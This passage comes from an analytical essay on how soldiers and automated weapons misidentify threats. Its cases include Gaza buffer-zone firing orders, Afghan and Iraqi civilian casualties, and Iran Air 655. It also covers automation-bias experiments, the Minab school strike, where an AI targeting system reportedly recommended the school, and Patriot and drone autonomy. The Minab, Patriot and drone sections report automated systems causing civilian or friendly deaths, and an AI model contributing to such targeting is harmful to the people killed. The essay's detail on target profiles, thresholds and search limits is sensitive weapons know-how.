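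The point about munitions also concerns only watching the shell land, and Fetchik and Montazzoli accept that observation is most useful before launch. Crews can still steer some weapons away after launch. The US Army's Afghanistan handbook describes steering a laser-guided bomb off its target into an area the crew has already cleared, if a risk to civilians appears after release.

The best argument for allowing fire without a camera on the target is that in a war between large states, with contested airspace and overloaded radio links, no army can keep a camera over every target, and a strike could come too late if it had to wait for one. That is a good reason not to make cameras compulsory. It supports firing at a radar that is transmitting or a gun that has just fired, but not harassment fire on a crossroads where no sensor has identified anything.

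It is hard to learn from mistakes when no one can see where the fire lands. Australian doctrine suggests checking unobserved fire through secondary effects, such as a slowdown in the enemy's supplies. That might show whether the fire hurt the enemy, but it would reveal little about whether it also killed civilians.

### Firing zones in Gaza

Israeli soldiers have described zones in Gaza where crossing a line on the ground was enough to make someone a target. The soldiers could often see the person they were shooting at but couldn't tell who he was or what he intended, and under the orders they describe, they didn't need to know.

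In April 2025 Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group that campaigns against Israel's control of the Palestinians, published testimony from soldiers about a buffer zone just inside Gaza's border. More than ten soldiers testified, according to the Jerusalem Post. Israeli forces had razed homes and fields there to get a clear view. By December 2024 the zone was between 800 and 1,500 metres deep, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Israeli soldiers describe clearance of 'kill zone' on Gaza's edge*. Israel says it needs the zone to prevent another attack like the one on 7 October 2023, when thousands of Hamas-led fighters and gunmen crossed the border.

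In an account that CNN reported and Egypt Independent republished, a sergeant in the Armored Corps summed up the orders as "Adult, male – kill. Shoot to kill", and said that soldiers were to fire to drive women and children away. Middle East Eye quotes another soldier as saying that anyone who crossed "a certain line, that we have defined" counted as a threat. The sergeant recalled that reservists asked whether the Palestinians knew the zone existed, and that their commanders never gave a clear answer.

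A campaigning group made the testimony public, and a dozen or so soldiers can't show how every unit behaved. The Guardian's *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create 'kill zone', soldiers say* draws on its own interviews with four of them. A year later, officers with very different sympathies gave accounts of another line that further supported the testimony.

The yellow line marks the edge of the territory that Israeli forces hold under the ceasefire. Green Shaulov (2026), in *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, quotes an officer who said his battalion commander used to brief troops that any adult who crossed the line was subject to "shoot to kill". The officer said that in recent weeks an arrest procedure, ending at most with shots at the knees, had replaced this rule. Several officers linked the change to criticism of incidents in which troops shot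 a Palestinian who used crutches and killed two aid truck drivers.

The officers were unhappy about the softer rule. They acknowledged that not everyone who crossed was a fighter, but they believed Hamas might be using civilians to test the troops' reactions and would see restraint as weakness. Since they wanted to keep the old rule, they had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was.

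The Israeli military denied that its rules of engagement had changed. It told Green Shaulov that soldiers in Gaza must "remove any threat" but also do what they can to spare civilians who have no part in the fighting. It said it had clarified procedures after incidents it viewed as problematic, and that its forces act on an assessment of the threat in each case. This conflicts with the account of an order to shoot any adult who crosses, which would leave nothing to assess. The two accounts could both be partly true if the written rules required a judgment in each case and commanders on the ground simplified them.

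Cole and colleagues include a model rule that permits deadly force against specified units that enter a zone without permission, and a narrower one for those who have entered and failed to leave when warned. But under the law of armed conflict, civilians don't become lawful targets by entering a zone, whatever the zone's rule permits.

In Gaza, it seems that not everyone knows where the line is, and many people other than attackers have reasons to cross it. The edge of the buffer zone was hard to make out on the ground, according to the CNN report. Large yellow concrete blocks mark the later line, but Gower (2026), in *Explained*, reports that it keeps moving as Israel takes control of more land, so a family that settled at a safe distance can end up close to it. Many people also have homes, belongings and the bodies of relatives on the other side. The officers themselves said that Palestinians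 approached or crossed the line every day, which suggests that crossing it was weak evidence of an attack.

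## How often people misjudge threats, with and without machine advice

Nobody knows how often soldiers are wrong when they take someone for an attacker, because armies keep incomplete records of the civilians they kill and almost none of the people they considered shooting but didn't. The available figures show only how much harm mistaken identity causes.

### What the casualty records show

Larry Lewis (2018) studied recent American operations for CNA, an American research organisation. He attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops aimed at someone they wrongly took for a fighter. In the other common pattern, troops fired at a genuine target and also hit civilians nobody had noticed.

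In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw what they took to be four men digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Fighters had attacked them from near that spot before, and the post had come under attack every day the previous week. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one and wounded four, so there had been at least five people on the ridge.

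The second case resembles the one at the tree line. In February 2010, a bomb hit an Afghan army vehicle and someone opened fire from a nearby compound. A few minutes later, American snipers saw a man in a ditch holding what looked like a weapon, and they shot him when he climbed out still holding it. Afghan police officers who were with the snipers then realised he was a local farmer. The snipers might have learned this by asking the officers before shooting.

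More time does not always help. Later that month in Uruzgan province, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Analysts watching the video told the drone crew that children were present, but this information never reached the troops on the ground who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

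Soldiers also misidentify their own side, even though friendly forces try hard to be recognisable. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles, thought it might be a recognition panel and asked their controller whether there were friendly vehicles nearby. The controller said there were no friendly forces in the area, so the pilots decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

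The 17% may depend heavily on one set of air attacks on Marines at Nasiriyah, to which CNA attributes at least ten deaths. If all ten are among the 19, excluding them would lower the share to 9 of 99, or about 9%.

The figure for Afghanistan has a different weakness. It gives mistaken targets as a share of civilian casualties, whereas an error rate would give them as a share of everyone the troops targeted. If troops shot 100 civilians by mistake, those mistakes would be a tenth of their targets if they also shot 900 fighters, but a hundredth if they shot 9,900. Misidentification could account for half of the civilian casualties in both cases. The figure also leaves out cases where soldiers mistook an attacker for a civilian and suffered for it, and it counts a dead civilian only if somebody recognised him as a civilian. It is also hard to update, since the Pentagon's totals for 2025 do not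 separate mistaken targets from bystanders.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about seven minutes between the plane's take-off and the missile launch.

The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi missile attack killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark, and the navy then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait for the first shot. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement, Iran had since moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The navy had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July, and another American cruiser had warned off an F-14 the day before the Vincennes encountered Flight 655. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian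 boats when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, at a different time and on a different heading than usual.

The ship's identification supervisor queried the airliner's transponder but misused the control that set where the console listened for replies. The reply came from an Iranian military plane on the runway, in a code that F-14s from that base were known to use. The crew attributed this reply to the airliner. From then on, the officer who coordinated tactical information was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. The crew also tracked the airliner at an altitude entirely different from the one their equipment showed. The official investigators called this "scenario fulfillment" and said that the officer had unconsciously distorted data to fit what he expected.

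The altitude should have been a check on the transponder reply. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack was 1 in 10 before the query, and that a fighter was 50 times as likely as an airliner to send the F-14 code. The code would raise the chance to about 85%. If an airliner was five times as likely as a fighter to be at the true altitude, reading the altitude correctly would have lowered the chance to about 53%. A crew that misread the altitude as equally strong evidence of a fighter would have reached 97%. The crew's belief that the aircraft was a fighter had shaped how they read the altitude, so the second reading repeated the first mistake.

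Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also use the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The Naval Institute's account supports them on altitude, which the equipment displayed correctly, but not on identity, because the code that misled the crew also came through the equipment, after a person had misused it.

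The investigators concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he used, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly low near a battle. In signal detection theory, the failure to stop the attack on the Stark was a miss and the shooting down of Flight 655 was a false alarm. The navy had made its crews readier to fire without making them better at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

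People can misjudge a threat because they expect to see one. In September 1939, British Spitfire pilots shot down Hurricanes from their own air force at close range. Controllers had told them that three approaching aircraft had become 30, a number produced by false radar returns. The pilots, expecting German fighters, mistook the Hurricanes for them.

### Checkpoints

After the invasion of Iraq, American troops faced insurgents who looked like civilians instead of a uniformed enemy. CNA reports that the troops then caused most of their noncombatant casualties along roads, at checkpoints and around convoys, when a driver did not respond to signals or warnings as the soldiers expected. In mid-2005 American forces in Iraq issued new guidance, changed their tactics and began to track these shootings, which became less common but did not stop. CNA gives no counts, but it says that nobody carried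 the lessons over to Afghanistan, where troops had the same problem. The UN figures for Afghanistan cited earlier have no matching count of drivers who really were bombers.

The closest thing to an error rate is a remark by General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan. He told troops in 2010 that they had shot an amazing number of people in such incidents and that, to his knowledge, none had proved to be a threat. If he was right, nearly all those shootings were false alarms. That fits the earlier checkpoint example, in which a driver who ignored the signal was harmless 91% of the time, even with a bomb in 1 car out of 50. If only 1 car in 1,000 carried a bomb, the figure would be about 99.5%. A bomber who got through and detonated would not be among the people shot, so the remark can't be used to estimate how often soldiers failed to recognize a real threat.

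### What happened when the rules tightened

Stricter rules introduced in 2005, 2007 and 2008 to protect Afghan civilians did not stop incidents that killed many of them. In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate. McChrystal took command soon afterwards and changed how units prepared as well as when they could fire. Planners looked for ways to avoid needing artillery or air strikes, such as placing snipers in key positions beforehand. Units also used surveillance to learn the "pattern of life" in an area, so that they would not mistake ordinary activity for a threat. For example, a patrol that knows farmers cut grass on a ridge every morning starts with a better estimate of p when it sees people there.

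The international force then caused fewer casualties over time. CNA found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among the troops, and in some settings the mission went better. CNA's explanation is that the changes moved decisions earlier, so soldiers had fewer to make in the heat of the moment.

Many soldiers believed the opposite, like the one who warned Gaston about body bags. Neither side can simply compare death totals. The deadliest year of the war for American troops was 2010, which might seem to support these soldiers, but the United States also sent many more troops that year and fought in places it had previously left alone.

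CNA's finding also doesn't prove that restraint adds no risk for troops. It compares periods in which much else changed, it comes from an analyst who had worked on the military's own civilian casualty studies, and the 2018 report gives no figures for the decline. Total casualties could also have stayed level even if some patrols lost people because air support did not come, as long as others met fewer attacks or planned better. The best-supported lesson is that preparation matters, since the three earlier attempts relied mainly on telling people when not to shoot and had much less effect.

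### Following a robot that guesses

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, contributed to the Patriot missile crews' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a machine whose advice was worthless.

Participants played drone operators in a simulation. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. The participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Before they began, the experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the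 robot told them that it was fallible and that the choice was theirs.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group ended up doing worse than a coin toss. This follows from the design. If people are right two times out of three, a robot that contradicts them at random is wrong in two out of three disagreements. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed 67.9% of the answers disputed by a humanlike robot and 65.1% of those disputed by a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. They changed their answers more often when they had been unsure, and were less willing to switch from civilian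 to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust, which seems a fair description of the outcome, but it is less clear that the participants were foolish. They never learned whether their answers were right, and they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the average laboratory participant in about four rounds out of 12, while the random robot disagreed in six, and few people could tell the two apart. A patrol leader who never finds out whether a suspected threat was real is in much the same position. However, these participants were students and members of the public under no real stress, and the task did not resemble military target identification.

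### Experience, training and trust

A larger experiment found less deference. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden planes. After most answers they received advice that was randomly right or wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. Some read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested.

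People changed their answer 23% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to Holbrook's 58% to 67%, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People who got every practice plane right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

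The curve has two limitations. It measures reliance on the machine rather than bias, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Its expert end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. On the easier planes, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described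 as well tested, whereas the description made little difference to the civilians.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make undue distrust a far bigger problem than undue trust. That figure is probably inflated. Advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds would mean people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The study counts advice as followed only when someone changes their answer, so the figure seems to include people who were right from the start.

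The cadets' result is encouraging, but training is only one possible explanation. They took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and none was choosing whether to kill anyone. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A good system may therefore leave its users less prepared for its failures. The researchers add that standing procedures could also do harm if they told personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, and that the error would then come from senior commanders rather than the operator.

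People seem warier of a machine's advice about what is right than of its reports about what is there. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another called the system useful for intelligence but not for advice. These are people's own accounts of their reasoning, while Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did. Distrust of a machine's moral advice is also compatible with trust in its factual reports. A soldier could refuse to let a machine decide whether a strike is worth a civilian's life and still believe its report that no civilians are present.

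### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN story that KEYT carried. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths.

The most important difference between the school and the tree line is that the people choosing the target could have checked the school. It could not move or hide, and nobody was shooting from it. Wes Bryant, who had advised the Pentagon on targeting until the previous year, told The Intercept (2026) that working with outdated imagery was common, but that a first image is only the start of developing a target. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

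The broad cause is fairly well established, although Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November. Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the school and that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, the preliminary inquiry found that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied on coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officers thought the site was an Iranian naval base.

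Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the UN mission concluded the United States had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the military site next door. This is compatible with the outdated-data account, in which the missile hit the place its users had targeted, but they were wrong about what was there. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime.

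AI's part in the mistake is disputed. The American military used Maven, a system that combines intelligence and helps to find targets. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, and David Petraeus, a retired general, says he believes a human made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault.

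Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the Bloomberg investigation in a partisan newsletter. Officials involved in the unpublished review listed overreliance on AI alongside old imagery and staff cuts, so the headline claims more than the evidence supports. "Overreliance" could describe several different failures. Maven might have misread the site, correctly passed on an old record that people had failed to update, or produced targets faster than the remaining staff could check them. Kahn and colleagues note that one American unit used Maven to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion. If 1% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date, ten strikes will hit the wrong thing unless someone catches the errors.

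Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this and the Bloomberg report are both right, people accepted a machine's recommendation and disregarded a machine's warning about the same target. Even if a human made the final decision, as Petraeus believes, that person could have approved the strike after looking only at the recommendation.

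Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automated check could well detect a playground that a tired analyst has missed. But it would not have protected the school in Minab if officials had been free to ignore it, as they reportedly ignored the earlier alerts.

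## How a firing rule is written into a weapon

A patrol leader can obey the order "return fire at whoever is shooting at you" without being told what counts as shooting or how to identify the shooter. The engineers building the gun on the mast have to define both as sensor readings, and someone has to choose how strong those readings must be before the gun fires.

### Turning an order into settings

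The most important setting is the target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises weapons, used landmines to explain the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything over 150. Soldiers lay anti-vehicle mines to destroy enemy vehicles, but a tractor can also set one off. Other weapons use the heat-shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a vessel or the radar signature of a missile.

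A narrow profile can miss real targets, such as a tank under a tarpaulin, while a crude one matches things nobody meant to attack. If a weapon homes in on engine heat, a commander who uses it against enemy armour on a busy road is also using it against every car there. Article 36 argues that commanders need to know everything that falls within the profile, including things the designers never intended it to match.

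Armies can make up for a crude target profile by limiting where and for how long a weapon searches. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes LOCAAS, an American weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It tested well, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

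A larger area means more harmless objects for the weapon to examine. If 62 square miles of countryside held 10,000 civilian vehicles, a false alarm rate of 1% would lead to 100 wrong attacks, provided there were enough weapons to carry them out. Searching a tenth of that area would lead to about ten.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage. Suppose the area also holds 100 real launchers and the weapon recognises 90 of them, so 100 of its 190 matches are wrong. If ten single-use weapons each attack the first match they find, about five of those attacks would be wrong. Some weapons have a high limit built in. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle without further instructions, so one order to drop it can lead to 40 attacks.

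A weapon also needs conditions for stopping. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, DoDD 3000.09, requires it to finish an engagement within a time frame that fits what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask a person for further input. CNAS notes that a data link would have let LOCAAS ask for that input, but would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

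The confidence threshold takes the place of "reasonable certainty". Software gives each object a score for how well it matches the profile, and the weapon attacks only when the score is high enough. For the gun on the mast, the full set might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| The patrol's order | The gun's setting | What the setting misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at whoever is shooting at you | A warm shape within two metres of a muzzle flash | Whether that person fired |
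| Only into the tree line | A boundary on a map | A family that moved in yesterday |
| Only during this patrol | A six-hour timer | A ceasefire after two hours |
| Be reasonably certain | A score of at least 0.9 | Anything the sensors can't measure |
| Use no more force than you need | At most three bursts | Whether the first burst was enough |
| Stop when the threat ends | Hold fire after 20 seconds without a flash | Whether the rifleman has surrendered or is reloading |

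### The parts that translate badly

A gun can be programmed to keep to a boundary, a timer and a count of bursts more strictly than a frightened soldier can. Hostile intent is much harder to turn into a setting, because no list of indicators covers every case. For the shepherd on his phone, engineers could write "a person holding a phone within 500 metres of a convoy", but that would also match anyone nearby making an ordinary call. Missile defences mostly avoid the problem, because there is no innocent explanation for an object that really is an incoming missile.

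A weapon that attacks people must also recognise anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, which is difficult. A person can surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt or dropping a rifle. A wounded man lying still may give off much the same heat as a man lying down to shoot. If the designers settle on one signal, such as raised hands, fighters can fake it to get past the gun.

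A person forms a reasonable belief from everything they know, while a score reflects only what the sensors measured and what the designers expected. The patrol leader may remember that villagers cut grass here every morning, but the gun cannot use that fact unless someone has entered it. Software trained to sort vehicles into tanks and lorries will also classify a combine harvester as one or the other, perhaps with a high score, unless its designers have given it a way to reject both.

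The threshold is fixed in advance, too. Schmitt and Schauss think the certainty the law requires depends on the stakes, and Haque would require more certainty than his minimum in some cases. A weapon can implement either view only if someone has worked out beforehand which stakes its sensors can detect and how far each should move the threshold.

### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.9 is a 90% probability only if 90% of the objects that receive it are targets. Software is calibrated if its scores meet this condition, but software that is calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another.

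Suppose engineers calibrate the gun on a test range where half of the moving shapes are attackers. A score of 0.9 there means the evidence is nine times as likely to come from an attacker as from a farmer. At the edge of the field, where 1 movement in 50 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 16%, well below the 38% threshold for a fair shot. A score of 0.5 gives 2%, so a government that tried to enforce Haque's minimum by setting the gun to fire at 0.5 would permit shooting people who are almost certainly farmers. A 90% probability at the field would require a score of about 0.998.

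If only the proportion of attackers has changed, engineers who know the new proportion can correct the scores with simple arithmetic. This doesn't work when the evidence itself has changed, for example because local farmers carry long-handled tools or snow has altered the background. The engineers then need new examples from the place of use, and someone has to find out what each object really was. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the gun's identifications are wrong, they would need to check about 300 in a row and find no mistakes. An army at war may struggle to do this, particularly where nobody can inspect what the gun hit.

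An error rate also depends on what counts as one decision. A gun that checks a bush ten times a second makes 600 checks in a minute. If each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the gun has about a 6% chance of firing at the bush within that minute. A manufacturer's claim of 99.99% accuracy would be true for each check but not for the whole minute.

### The same mistake in every unit

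If one soldier mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the next may still get it right, but weapons that run the same software are more likely to repeat a mistake. Suppose that 100 guard posts each see one harmless water tanker of the same model. If each post has a human crew with an independent 1% chance of mistaking the tanker for a missile launcher, the average is one wrong attack, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If the posts instead have guns that all run the same software, with a 1% chance that it misclassifies this model, the average is still one wrong attack, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100.

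Real crews share training and orders, so their mistakes are related too, though probably less closely. Shared software has an advantage, because one update can correct every gun. But until somebody notices the problem, a second gun that agrees with the first adds almost no evidence.

Whoever chooses the threshold therefore makes a decision about every later shot. When a technician lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, every gun that receives the change applies it in full, whereas some troops whom a general tells to be more aggressive will follow the order cautiously and a few may ignore it.

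### What is verified, when and by whom

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) splits the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether things of a given kind are lawful targets, and confirming that the particular object is of that kind. The last task is necessary because even if a missile launcher is a lawful target, the object on the sensor may be a lorry.

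Ship and base defences against missiles have the longest record. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. People decide beforehand that incoming missiles and military aircraft are lawful targets, and they choose when to switch the gun on. The gun checks each track in the seconds before it fires. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so the crew has little time to verify any one target. They can more easily check the surroundings, such as whether friendly aircraft are due to pass. Sari points out that such systems have mostly operated where there are few civilians.

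The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, attacks radars. According to its manufacturer, it flies to a preset area, circles, and compares any radar signal it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. If it finds a match, it dives at the transmitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People choose the area, build the library and set the required level of certainty before launch, while the weapon confirms the individual radar. The weapon's task is fairly narrow, because the signal it looks for is also what makes the radar a military target.

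A weapon that searches an area for vehicles has more to do. Sari bases an example on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera. According to its maker, the pilot normally chooses a type of target and assigns one to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It would have to recognise vehicles by visual features it had learned, perhaps tracks and a long barrel, which are only a proxy for what matters in law, whether the vehicle is a military objective. If it found several, it would also choose one and follow it until impact. If it kept learning in the field and adjusted its own profile or threshold, it would change the rule that people had approved.

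| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What the weapon checks before an attack | A person's part after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Kind of target, when to switch it on | Whether a track matches the profile | Can override, often within seconds |
| Radar hunter | Signal library, area, required certainty | Whether a signal matches and is still there | None required |
| Area search for vehicles | Kinds of vehicle, profiles, area, priorities, required certainty | Whether each object matches, and which to attack | None required, though some designs keep an operator |

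A weapon that searches for people would have an even harder task, because it would have to distinguish fighters from farmers who may look the same and recognize when a fighter surrenders.

Sari concludes that operators cannot complete their duty to verify the target when they switch such a weapon on, because the weapon hasn't found it yet. They can't complete the proportionality assessment either, since nobody can estimate the harm around a target whose location is unknown. Operators could have the weapon consult a person before it attacks, which would slow it down. They could leave the judgment to the weapon, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or they could program it to break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, which would make it much less useful. A Harpy that senses only radar signals couldn't do this.

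The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and cannot hand that decision to a machine. Sari answers that a weapon which selects its own targets necessarily makes part of this assessment, because it has to classify the object it finds. That seems to describe such weapons accurately, but it doesn't refute the ICRC's claim about the law. If the law does reserve the decision for people, armies are not allowed to use such weapons where the object could turn out to be a civilian lorry.

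### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

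In his statement, Caplin blames a profile for anti-radiation missiles that was too wide and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that matched it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Patriot computer's criteria reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available. A profile limited to the missiles Iraq was likely to have might have excluded the Tornado. The pilot was also descending rapidly, about a minute's flying time from the battery.

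The remaining safeguard was a coded identification query, which the Tornado did not answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the aircraft's equipment, which seemed to the crew to be working. Under the battery's procedure, the lack of a reply supported the missile classification, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

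The UK Ministry of Defence also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. "Autonomous" here probably means that the battery was working without its normal links to other units, since FlightGlobal connects the autonomous mode with the battery's communications equipment. Those links might have carried news of a returning Tornado.

In April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a separate incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot attacked the battery's radar, but nobody died. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the invasion and called the rate unacceptable. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, which is consistent with that rate (two out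 of 11).

That 18% is the share of shots that were wrong. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of friendly passes that ended in a shootdown, must have been far lower, because the coalition deployed 54 batteries, according to the U.S. Army, and they let a great many friendly aircraft pass. If friendly aircraft had come within range 100,000 times, for example, two shootdowns would mean a false alarm rate of 0.002%. A designer could cite that rate as a success, but a pilot who flew past the batteries every day might care more about the 18%.

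The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the shootdowns in a classified report. According to SpaceNews, its public summary found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. A larger role for operators might not have helped much without both better information and better training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied".

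Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the weakness behind the incidents "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had the resolve to fix it.

### The test near Bakhmut

The public account of the Bakhmut test comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who described it to New Scientist in June 2026 at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays what he said. In 2024, ten quadcopters flew to the front with no radio link and no video, and searched for targets in what he called "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

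Some of the settings are easy to infer from this. The area was fixed in advance, since the mode came on when the drones reached it, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Battery life would have limited how long the mode could run. If each drone could attack only once, the ten drones could make at most ten attacks. Kokhanovskyy did not describe the target profile or the threshold, but his remark that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests a profile that covered people and vehicles in general. If so, the intended safeguard for civilians was a belief that none were there, as in the free-fire zones of Vietnam. Nothing in his account suggests that the drones could recognise a soldier who was surrendering.

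The reported result is also weak evidence. Nobody was watching, so the later inspection could show only what was left. It could not establish whether the drones had caused all of it, whether the soldiers had been trying to surrender, or what happened to the drones that hit nothing. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that armies do better with people in control, but two soldiers and a truck are not enough to support that conclusion or the opposite one.

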